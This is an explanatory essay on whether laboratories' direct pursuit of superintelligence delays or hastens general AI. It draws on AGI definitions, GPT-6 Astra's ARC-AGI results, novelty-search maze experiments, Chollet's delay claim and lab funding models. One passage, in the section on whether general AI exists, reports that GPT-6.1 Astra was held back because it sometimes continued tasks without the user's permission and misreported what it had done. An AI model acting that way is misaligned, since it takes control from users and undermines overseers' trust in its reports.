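# Whether pursuing superintelligence directly delays or accelerates progress toward general AI

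## What the question means

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a capable person can, across fields, including tasks it wasn't built for. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people in practically every intellectual field. The leading laboratories used to name general AI as their goal. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that started out with that purpose. More recently, some companies have used the word "superintelligence" instead. OpenAI's chief executive calls OpenAI a superintelligence research company, Microsoft has a superintelligence team, Meta runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, and another company is named Safe Superintelligence Inc.

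Pursuing superintelligence directly could speed up progress toward general AI, for instance by attracting money and researchers, or slow it by committing them to a harder approach. Which of these happens is a question of fact, but some of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "general AI" and "pursuing superintelligence directly". People also often claim a delay without saying what it is measured against.

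### How far the definitions differ

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares this with Google's definition (AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks) and Microsoft's (the point at which an AI matches human performance at all tasks). OpenAI's definition requires AI to outperform humans, while the other two require it only to match them. Microsoft's covers all tasks rather than most, and only OpenAI's mentions autonomy, the ability to work without someone directing each step. None of the three specifies which human AI is compared with. Fletcher and Khan point out that it could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody, and that each standard would require a very different machine.

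OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed between themselves on a cruder definition of AGI, as AI that generates at least $100 billion in profits. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* reports that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached that threshold. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold rewards companies for delaying a declaration of AGI or keeping the term vague. The two companies have since revised their deal, and Windows Central's *Microsoft’s vision for Humanist superintelligence* reports that an independent expert panel would now verify any claim to have reached AGI. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test based on jobs. An AI agent passes if an employer hires it without learning that it is an AI, and "transformative AI" has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

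Academic definitions mostly focus on the ability to cope with what is new. In Fletcher and Khan's survey, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and Pei Wang defines it as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills. He objects to task scores because a developer can raise them with enough data or narrow tuning. By his definition, a system could earn its owner $100 billion and still show little general intelligence. Morris and colleagues, in a proposal from Google DeepMind, replace the single threshold with levels based on performance and breadth.

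Aguirre's definition is among the most demanding. It requires autonomy, generality and intelligence together, each matching or exceeding top human capability. A system that met it would be not far short of superintelligence, whereas a very successful product might meet the profit threshold. The choice of definition matters because the closer general AI is to superintelligence, the less a laboratory's choice of which to aim at can affect when general AI arrives.

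### Whether general AI already exists

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He had been more careful earlier in the briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interprets Brockman's remarks as a claim about how people will look back on the period, rather than a finding that Astra had passed a test for AGI. Elon Musk had already claimed, in court filings against OpenAI, that GPT-4, a model from 2023, amounted to a form of AGI.

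The strongest measured support for Brockman is probably ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation that puts a system into unfamiliar environments where it has to explore, infer the rules and plan. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* attributes the gap to what the model can retain. The standard set-up lets it keep notes of its own choosing, while the adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the foundation says a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed mechanisms and goals.

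Analysts disagree about whether Astra counts as AGI. Forrester, a research firm, classes it as an early form of "competent" AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, though the firm's analysts concede that the learning lasts only for a session and the collaboration is unreliable. The AGI Society thinks the published evidence does not yet support the claim. Diario TI, which reports both verdicts, fairly cautions sceptics that nobody has published a comparable test for many abilities, and that the lack of a test doesn't show that Astra would fail it.

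Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) distinguishes three things people mean by AGI. The first is a system that does well-specified tasks as a person would, under human supervision. The second is a system that can be left to work alone, and the third is superintelligence. People who say that AI has already reached human level nearly always mean the supervised system, and people who deny it mean something stronger.

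This settles much of the dispute, but not all of it. A new employee remembers the next day what she has learnt. If Astra does not retain what it learns after a session ends, it lacks an ability that she has, whatever we call the system. In late September, OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes continued with tasks without asking the user's permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. An employer would not trust an employee who behaved this way to work unsupervised. If general AI means a system that can do nearly everything a capable person can, the public evidence does not show that it exists, but it would be rash to say the evidence shows that it doesn't.

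If general AI means AI that works under supervision, it may already have arrived, in which case the only question left is whether OpenAI's turn towards superintelligence in 2025 sped up or delayed Astra. The arrival date of AI that can work without supervision is still open.

### Why a superintelligence would also be a general AI

General AI cannot arrive later than superintelligence, because a machine that outdoes the best people in practically every field can also do what a capable person does. If a laboratory pursuing superintelligence directly builds it in 2034, general AI exists by 2034 at the latest. If general AI would otherwise have arrived in 2036, the direct pursuit cannot have delayed it.

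Pursuing superintelligence directly could therefore delay general AI in only a few ways. A laboratory may spend its money without building anything general, leaving someone else to do it later. It may succeed but take longer, because it works for years on methods that only a superintelligence needs when it could have built an ordinary general AI sooner. Or it may first build systems that are superhuman in a few fields and poor in the rest, so that none is general until the last weaknesses are fixed.

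That narrow route can bring superintelligence sooner but general AI later. Suppose conventional work would produce general AI in 2031 and superintelligence in 2037, while the narrow route would produce both in 2034. Superintelligence would then come three years earlier and general AI three years later, so the claims that a laboratory taking this route "speeds up AI" and "delays general AI" would both be true.

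This all assumes the usual definition of superintelligence, but Microsoft is working towards something else. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's model-building division, Microsoft AI, describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on their autonomy. Such a system could outperform every doctor and still not be a general AI, so Microsoft could fully achieve its stated goal without changing G. The usual definition also has a smaller gap, because the word "practically" allows exceptions. Fletcher and Khan observe that a system can be superhuman at closed, well-specified tasks and brittle in open-ended situations. A machine could conceivably outperform every physicist and lawyer but fail at an office manager's routine work.

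### Four meanings of direct pursuit

Direct pursuit means organising research around superintelligence, without making general AI or products an intermediate goal. The phrase covers at least four plans, and a laboratory can follow more than one.

In the plainest sense, pursuing superintelligence directly means selling no products along the way. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Ilya Sutskever and two partners announced in June 2024, is the standard example of such a straight-shot laboratory. This plan determines where a laboratory's money comes from and how its staff spend their time, but not what kind of machine they build. A laboratory aiming at general AI could also do without products, as OpenAI once expected to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalls in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post, that at the start "we thought we were just going to do great research", with no idea that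 they would have to build a product company or raise so much capital.

Another plan is to build an automated AI researcher first and leave much of the remaining work to it. Research automation is the general term for using AI systems to develop AI systems. It becomes recursive self-improvement when AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with little or no human work. The attraction is speed, and Altman suggests in *The Gentle Singularity* that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. The automated researcher need not be a general AI, but it has to be very good at AI research.

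A laboratory can also aim for superhuman skill in a few fields first and broaden it later. Systems with narrow superhuman skill have existed for years. Aguirre cites chess, Go and poker, and Fletcher and Khan add that search engines and spreadsheets have long beaten any person at one task without anybody calling them AGI. In a newer example, Suleyman reports that MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, solved up to 85% of the diagnostic case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where human doctors reach about 20% at most. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only diagnosis. Suleyman does not promise to broaden such systems into a general one, and he considers their narrowness an advantage because he expects a set of specialised systems to be easier to contain.

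The remaining possibility is that the work stays the same and only the name changes.

### How the word changed at OpenAI and Microsoft

Sometimes "superintelligence" is only a new label for AI, and the clearest case comes from a government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing US federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text, which applies the new term to exactly the technologies that the existing statute calls artificial intelligence, at least until the president or Congress adopts another definition. Trump's stated reason, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, is that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order does not direct any laboratory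 to do anything differently, so it does not by itself change when general AI will arrive.

OpenAI's case is less clear. TIME reports that in December 2024 Altman predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence" after it. A month later, in *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". In an essay on 10 June 2025, he wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, which quotes that line, takes the essay seriously but also treats it as an attempt to persuade by someone with a stake in the subject.

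OpenAI's leaders then returned to the older term, "AGI". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (11 December 2025), Altman is "almost certain" that the company will build superintelligence within another ten years, but a few lines later he says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Nine months later, Brockman used the phrase "AGI era".

These statements show little sign of a change in method. *Reflections* promises to keep giving people tools step by step, as OpenAI was already doing. On this evidence, superintelligence looks like a later stage of the same work, and the new name seems to describe where that work is heading, though budgets and staffing could show otherwise.

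Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. The revised deal lifted the ban, and on 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) adds that Karén Simonyan, the division's chief scientist, and other core leaders and researchers would shift their focus to the team. Axios presents the move as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI, though Suleyman says he rejects talk of such a race. Whatever the motive, Microsoft adopted the term "superintelligence" along with gaining permission to train much larger models. If Microsoft does affect when general AI arrives, the permission is more likely to be the cause than the new term.

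### Delay compared with what

Pursuing superintelligence directly delays general AI if general AI arrives later than it would have otherwise, and accelerates it if general AI arrives earlier. The size of the effect is the difference between the two dates. Only the actual date can be observed. Estimating the date in the comparison case, where nobody pursues superintelligence directly, requires specifying how the money, compute and researchers would have been used instead.

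There are three obvious candidates. The same resources might have gone into general AI, or into ordinary AI products, or into nothing to do with AI. Take a laboratory that aims at superintelligence, and suppose that in its world general AI arrives in 2034. The dates in this table are invented:

| What the same resources do in the comparison case | General AI arrives without the aim | Effect of the aim |
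|---|---|---|
| Work on general AI | 2032 | Two years' delay |
| Ordinary AI products | 2035 | One year's acceleration |
| Nothing in AI | 2037 | Three years' acceleration |

The laboratory does the same work in every row, but the answer changes from delay to acceleration depending on what would have happened otherwise. Someone who complains that superintelligence projects take researchers away from general AI has the first row in mind, an investor who says the billions would otherwise have gone into property has the last, and both can be right. The row for products is the hardest to fill in because product sales can pay for later research. With a higher guess about how much research they pay for, that row's date could fall before 2034, which would turn the acceleration into a delay.

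If a lab only relabels its existing work as superintelligence research, the same people are doing the same work they would have done under the old name, so the effect on progress toward general AI is zero, apart from any effect the new name has on investors, recruits and rivals.

In Microsoft's case, the answer depends on what the company would have done without its new aim. If it would have stayed within the limits of its old contract, the superintelligence team adds a large developer to the field and probably brings general AI nearer. If it would have used its new freedom to build general AI, a team that prefers specialised medical and energy systems diverts effort from that goal and is more likely to delay it.

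The comparison also has to specify how many laboratories change course, because general AI arrives when the first laboratory builds it. If one laboratory in a dozen takes a longer route, the date may not change unless that laboratory would have been first or the others would have learnt from its work. The date is more likely to change if all twelve take the longer route, because none would be left on the shorter one.

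## How the choice of goal steers research

Superintelligence is too distant a goal to guide daily research. Researchers need measurable results to decide what to try next, so a laboratory picks a nearer target, usually a score on a set of test problems. It keeps the changes that raise the score and drops the others. After a year, the score has probably influenced which ideas the laboratory keeps more than the goal of superintelligence has.

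Choosing work by its score does no harm as long as higher scores lead towards the goal. But some necessary steps may lower the score at first, or leave it unchanged, and a laboratory that relies on the score will reject them.

Researchers also tend to prefer tests on which they are already making progress. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded the ARC Prize, explained why in a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When one group makes a breakthrough on a test, other groups notice and try to beat that result, and the test becomes popular. A test on which nobody makes progress doesn't attract this attention, even if it measures something more important. Chollet's own test was nearly five years old by then, and ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop had found that very few people in his own network knew it existed.

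### A robot in a maze

Evolutionary computation provides a clear example of a sensible measure blocking progress. In this method, a program breeds candidate solutions, keeps those with the best scores and varies them to make the next generation. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley bred small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four more indicated roughly where the goal lay. A network solved the maze if the robot was within five units of the goal at the end of a fixed time.

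Lehman and Stanley compared two ways of deciding which networks to breed from. The direct search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, with the score

f = b − d

where d is the robot's final distance from the goal and b is a constant that keeps all scores positive. The novelty search ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. It scored a final position x by its average distance from the k nearest final positions of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier, unusual ones:

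ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest of those positions, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on, with k set to 15. A robot got a low score if it stopped where many others had stopped and a high score if it reached an empty corner, whether or not that corner was near the goal. The rest of the program was identical. To check that novelty search did more than wander aimlessly, the researchers also ran the program with random scores.

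| Maze | Novelty search | Direct search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

The direct search always solved the medium maze, but it needed about three times as many attempts (56,334 on average, against 18,274). On the hard maze it did no better than random scoring. The paper later gives four successes for the direct search rather than three, which doesn't change the result.

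The direct search got stuck because the hard maze has dead ends that run close to the goal. Robots that drive into one get high scores, so the program breeds from them, and soon much of the population ends up there. The real route starts by leading away from the goal. A robot that takes only the first part of it finishes farther from the goal and gets a lower score, so the program rarely breeds from it. Novelty search stops rewarding robots for entering a dead end once many have done so, and it gives the highest rewards to robots that reach the unexplored corridor.

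A second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, produced a similar pattern. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall far forward, because the first attempts at a rhythmic gait score no better than a long fall. Over 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from the direct search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the direct search covered 6.8 metres.

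### How far a laboratory resembles the maze

In a companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps in choosing a direction. If that holds for AI research, a measure of progress towards superintelligence should mislead researchers more than a measure of progress towards general AI.

Anyone testing for general AI can give people the same tasks and compare the results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation did this with about 500 members of the public. A laboratory aiming beyond human ability has no such comparison group, so it has to rely on tasks where it can check answers it could not have produced, such as mathematical proofs and computer programs. Progress on those tasks may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

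But the experiment favored novelty search in some respects. Lehman and Stanley chose mazes with deceptive dead ends, and novelty search relied heavily on the outer walls. When they removed two of those walls, robots could earn endless rewards by driving off in slightly different directions across the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only five runs out of 100. AI research is similarly unbounded, and a laboratory that rewarded every idea for being different would fund many worthless ones. Lehman and Stanley warn readers against concluding that novelty search is "better". They suggest using it to find a rough solution and then improving that solution with a direct objective.

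A more important difference is that the program could not revise its score, so it would have kept rewarding the same dead end. People who run a laboratory can work out why a project has stalled and choose another measure. Lehman and Stanley discuss something similar in their own field, where researchers lead a population through a series of graded tasks. They object that designing the series takes detailed knowledge of the route, which people lack when the goal is ambitious.

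AI researchers are somewhere in between, because they do not know the route to general AI but can often tell when a test has stopped being informative. ARC Prize announced a harder version of its test in March 2025 and an interactive one in March 2026. The maze is a better model of laboratories whose funding or reputation depends on a particular score, because they will find it harder to change course. It also fits a whole field better if every laboratory in it is chasing the same score.

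### The case against a single goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a similar complaint about the field as a whole. They think that AGI is a bad choice of "north star", meaning a single goal by which everybody steers, because it aggravates six existing problems, which they call traps:

- **Illusion of Consensus:** people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
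- **Supercharging Bad Science:** vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody can interpret or refute.
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality:** researchers treat a choice as purely technical when it is partly political or ethical.
- **Goal Lottery:** luck or incentives, rather than merit, determine which goals people adopt.
- **Generality Debt:** developers appeal to a tool's generality in order to put off decisions that will take more work later.
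- **Normalized Exclusion:** communities and disciplines with relevant knowledge get no say in the goals.

The Goal Lottery bears most directly on how fast research progresses. One of the paper's examples is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which the field neglected for decades for reasons that proved misguided. Meanwhile, industry invested heavily in expert systems, which turned out to be a bubble. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that today's shrinking variety of approaches could be a sign of the same mistake.

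The delay from bad science is more spread out, because researchers build on results that don't hold up. Generality Debt has a similar effect. A team that never defines "general" can't tell whether its system has become more general, and will eventually have to define it anyway.

The paper mentions superintelligence only in passing, as another contested term, but some of the traps seem worse there. Microsoft applies the term to specialised systems, which is not its usual sense, so two laboratories could announce the same goal and do nearly opposite research, an extreme form of the Illusion of Consensus. There are also few ways to measure ability above human level, which leaves more room for incentives to determine what counts as progress. A laboratory that picks out a few fields may incur less Generality Debt because it has to be specific about what it wants, whereas one that expects a superintelligence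 to sort out the details later incurs a lot.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure any delay. They want computing power spread across many specific goals, and they are not asking for general AI to arrive sooner. If the field must have one overall aim, they propose benefiting human beings. They also concede that better definitions of AGI might lessen some of the traps. If the field took their advice, general AI could arrive later because less research would aim at it, or earlier if the missing idea turned out to lie in a neglected approach.

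### What a bold goal makes possible

The history of deep learning also supports the opposite argument, that a distant goal can justify long work that product revenue would not fund. During the decades when the field was neglected, a manager who judged every project by its current results would have cancelled the work. The people who continued needed a reason that did not depend on those results, such as a distant goal.

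The direct search in the maze failed because the program rewarded closeness to the goal in every generation, not because it had a goal. A laboratory that cares only about eventually reaching superintelligence can spend several years moving away from it. A straight-shot laboratory is in principle well placed to do this, since it has no customers asking for a better model next quarter.

The ARC Prize is a small example of how a goal can steer research. Knoop and Chollet launched it in June 2024, offering more than $1 million for progress on a set of coloured-grid puzzles with no commercial use. Knoop expected the puzzles to last for years. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, few of which would have had a business reason to work on the puzzles without the prize.

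But a laboratory that ignores both products and tests still needs a way to notice that it is stuck. The robots with random scores had no misleading measure either, and they solved the hard maze only four times in 40. Such a laboratory depends on its leaders' judgement, which may be excellent. If it isn't, they could take years to find out, whereas a company with a bad product usually hears about it within weeks.

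### Chollet's five to ten years

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet also made the most explicit claim of delay, saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He argued that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that nearly everyone's effort had gone into large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT, because of the excitement OpenAI set off. He regards language models as an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI.

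OpenAI's stated goal at the time was general AI, so the claim is not directly about superintelligence. But any goal could lead to secrecy and crowding if a leading laboratory pursues it successfully enough for others to copy it. OpenAI has also continued with the same line of models since it turned towards superintelligence.

Chollet did not explain how he arrived at his estimate that OpenAI delayed general AI by five to ten years. Suppose the damage began in March 2023 with the GPT-4 report, which Knoop criticised for sharing no technical detail. OpenAI cannot have delayed anything that would have happened before then, so without OpenAI, general AI would have arrived in 2023 at the earliest. A delay of five to ten years would put its actual arrival no earlier than 2028 to 2033. If general AI arrives before 2028, the estimate is wrong, unless the damage began earlier.

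Even if general AI does not arrive until 2030, the low end of Chollet's estimate, a five-year delay, implies that somebody would otherwise have built it by 2025. That is quite optimistic, since he said in the same interview that the field had "almost nothing" for planning and reasoning, which he considers essential. Open publication and more varied research would have had to fill that gap in about two years.

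### Whether secrecy slows the field

The first half of Chollet's claim is plausible even if the number is too high. He recalled that four years earlier, laboratories had openly shared all their best results. Knoop credited that openness with producing the transformer, the network design that language models use. When laboratories stop publishing, they repeat one another's experiments, and outsiders who might have combined their ideas never see them. Failures also go unreported. Chollet said that the big laboratories had done badly on his test and published nothing about it.

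Secrecy also encourages research, because a company that can keep a discovery to itself has more reason to pay for the next one. Knowledge still spreads, since researchers take what they know to new employers, and rivals can see from a product that something is possible even if nobody explains how it works. Neither Chollet nor Knoop offered a measurement of the net effect.

The ARC Prize results list gives a rough idea of how long the leaders can now stay ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in the entry for 2 September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.46% about six weeks later, on 13 October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.72% about ten weeks after GPT-6, on 9 November. That is very little time to develop a new method from scratch, so Google and Anthropic were probably already working on similar methods.

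On this evidence, secrecy among the leading companies delays the followers by months rather than years. It may still waste a lot of money, since three companies have paid to learn much the same thing. It may also hurt those further behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose trained parameters are public, scored 5.81% in October, though differences in size and computing power could explain as much of its gap with the leaders as secrecy does.

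A straight-shot laboratory might slow others more than OpenAI has. OpenAI publishes less than it used to, but anyone can use its products and see what they do. A laboratory with no products and no papers gives other researchers almost nothing to learn from. The effect depends on whether it has discovered anything they haven't.

### Whether language models are a detour

The second half of the claim depends on whether language models lead to general AI. If they do, crowding onto them brought it nearer.

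In 2024 Chollet described a language model as a very large curve fitted to data. It stores many reusable patterns and program fragments, which it can apply to situations close to its training data, but it cannot adapt to really new ones. He argued that a system has to search for a new program for each such situation. This search can work from only one or two examples, but the number of possible programs quickly becomes enormous. He wanted a hybrid that reasons by searching and uses neural networks to guide the search. He thought building this would be harder than enlarging the curve.

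Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, said he had friends who expected the reverse. They thought language models already had most of what was needed, and that within a couple of years labs would add deliberate reasoning by rewarding chains of thought that ended in correct answers. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, makes a different version of the criticism, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he or she had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that it was a strange kind of superintelligence that still could not drive a car everywhere a person can, when most 17-year-olds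 learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

Chollet focuses mainly on new problems, while LeCun focuses on the physical world and how little practice people need to master it. If today's methods cannot produce these abilities, researchers who crowd onto them are not working on methods that could, and general AI comes later. One person objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The first objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why billions of hours of driving data have not made up for those years. The eight-year-old's physical skills matter less if general AI means intellectual work, but driving is harder to dismiss because it takes judgement more than strength.

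### The ARC-AGI scores from 2024 to 2026

Chollet's argument is easier to test than LeCun's, because he had built a benchmark, ARC-AGI, for the ability he thought language models lacked. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small games without instructions.

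GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles in 2020. By June 2024, according to Patel, the best results with a small language model were around 35%. Knoop said then that the longer the test went unsolved, the stronger the argument would be that progress had stalled and new ideas were needed. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, a commentary from the time, also noted this.

ARC-AGI-1 did not survive for long. In the 2025 competition, which limited how much computing power entrants could use, the best entry still solved only 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. These are some of the later scores on the results list of ARC Prize:

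| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

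The last column exaggerates the jump in September. GPT-6's 99.95% matches Astra's result with the adapter. The 62.7% from the standard set-up is probably the fairer comparison with the July scores, and it is still a very large increase in eight weeks.

In an August 2024 talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet attributed apparent progress in some areas where LLMs were weak to superficial, brittle fixes. Two years later, he was among the early reviewers of ARC Prize's report on Astra, which calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but Astra used fewer than the typical human solver on 96% of levels.

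Knoop nevertheless wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the claim about the lost years in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, a month after Astra's launch.

### Whether the high scorers are still language models

Chollet could reply that the systems that beat his test are no longer the kind he was criticising. In 2024 he said that language models could not learn anything new while in use. Astra does something that looks a lot like such learning. While playing an unfamiliar game, it writes itself notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects are, what the rules seem to be, and which moves to make in what order.

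ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could run code. In a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. This is close to the search for new programs that Chollet had called for, and he had said in 2024 that giving a model a code interpreter would be legitimate. The open-source entry that won ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3 is similar, using a small language model that plays each game by writing and running Python.

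However, these systems were developed from the models that Chollet called an off-ramp. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. In pre-training, a language model learns from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results, roughly as Patel's friends had predicted. In practice, the language model is the outer structure and writes programs when needed, whereas Chollet expected program search to be on the outside, with neural networks inside it.

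Chollet therefore seems to have been largely right about what was missing but wrong about where it would come from. He could still argue that laboratories wasted time on bigger models before they turned to reasoning. But that period lasted a few years at most, and it produced models the laboratories could build on. Chollet said that a reasoning system without an extensive memory would not be very useful. On present evidence, the concentration of research on language models looks more likely to have brought general AI nearer than to have delayed it by five years.

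### What the scores cannot show

A high score on ARC-AGI-1 does not require a general system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Large models are more general, but the evidence for that is the many other things they can do, not their ARC scores.

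Readers also cannot tell from the scores how much a laboratory prepared for the test. Chollet warned in 2024 that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which would defeat the test's purpose. Laboratories have a strong incentive to do this because a record score makes headlines, and for that reason Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt whether ARC does more good than harm. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them, but laboratories can still train it on games of the same type. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the rise in scores since July came from such training.

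The tests also do not address LeCun's complaint or measure several other abilities that general AI needs. The ARC-AGI-3 games do not involve working with people, remembering mistakes from a month earlier or deciding whether a task is worth doing.

Chollet's claim depends on comparing what happened after nearly everyone moved to language models with what would have happened if more researchers had worked on something else. The scores only measure the first. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* provides some evidence about one alternative, a program that uses no neural networks and searches directly for short rules that explain the examples. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

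Both figures are far below the 95% that the large language models achieve, and Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. But theirs is a two-person project, compared here with systems from some of the best-funded laboratories in the world. With even a hundredth of the money that has gone into language models, such an approach would probably have scored higher than 13%, though nobody knows how much higher.

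## How laboratories with and without products pay for research

Researchers often have to test an AI idea at a large scale to learn how useful it is, and large experiments are expensive. A laboratory can get the money from investors, who hope for a return later, or from customers, who pay for what its models can do today.

A straight-shot laboratory has no revenue, so it depends entirely on investors. It can spend nearly all its computing power on research, and its staff don't have to handle customers' complaints. But when money runs low, it has to persuade investors to provide more, usually without a product to show them.

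A laboratory with products needs compute both for experiments and training and for running its finished models for customers. It also needs engineers to keep the service working and people to sell it. In return it gets revenue, a steady supply of examples of its models failing at real tasks, and growth figures that help it raise more money from investors.

Customers also make planning harder. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will use. Buying too much shrinks their margins, and buying too little causes customers to hit usage limits and leave, as Anthropic's were in danger of doing in April 2026. A straight-shot laboratory only has to predict its own needs. However, a laboratory that has overestimated demand can run experiments on the spare chips if it can still pay for them.

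### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist when ChatGPT turned it from a research laboratory into a product company. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says the change left him and his team with fewer resources for studying the safety of advanced AI. He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

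Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI's first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that "it will not do anything else up until then". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as adding that this would insulate SSI from the pressures of running a complicated product in a "competitive rat race".

Investors did not seem to mind that SSI had no product. It raised $1 billion within four months of its founding, at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $30 billion or slightly above. It had around 20 employees by the second round and discouraged them from mentioning the company on LinkedIn. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. James Cham, a venture capitalist whose firm had not invested, called the company "super-high risk".

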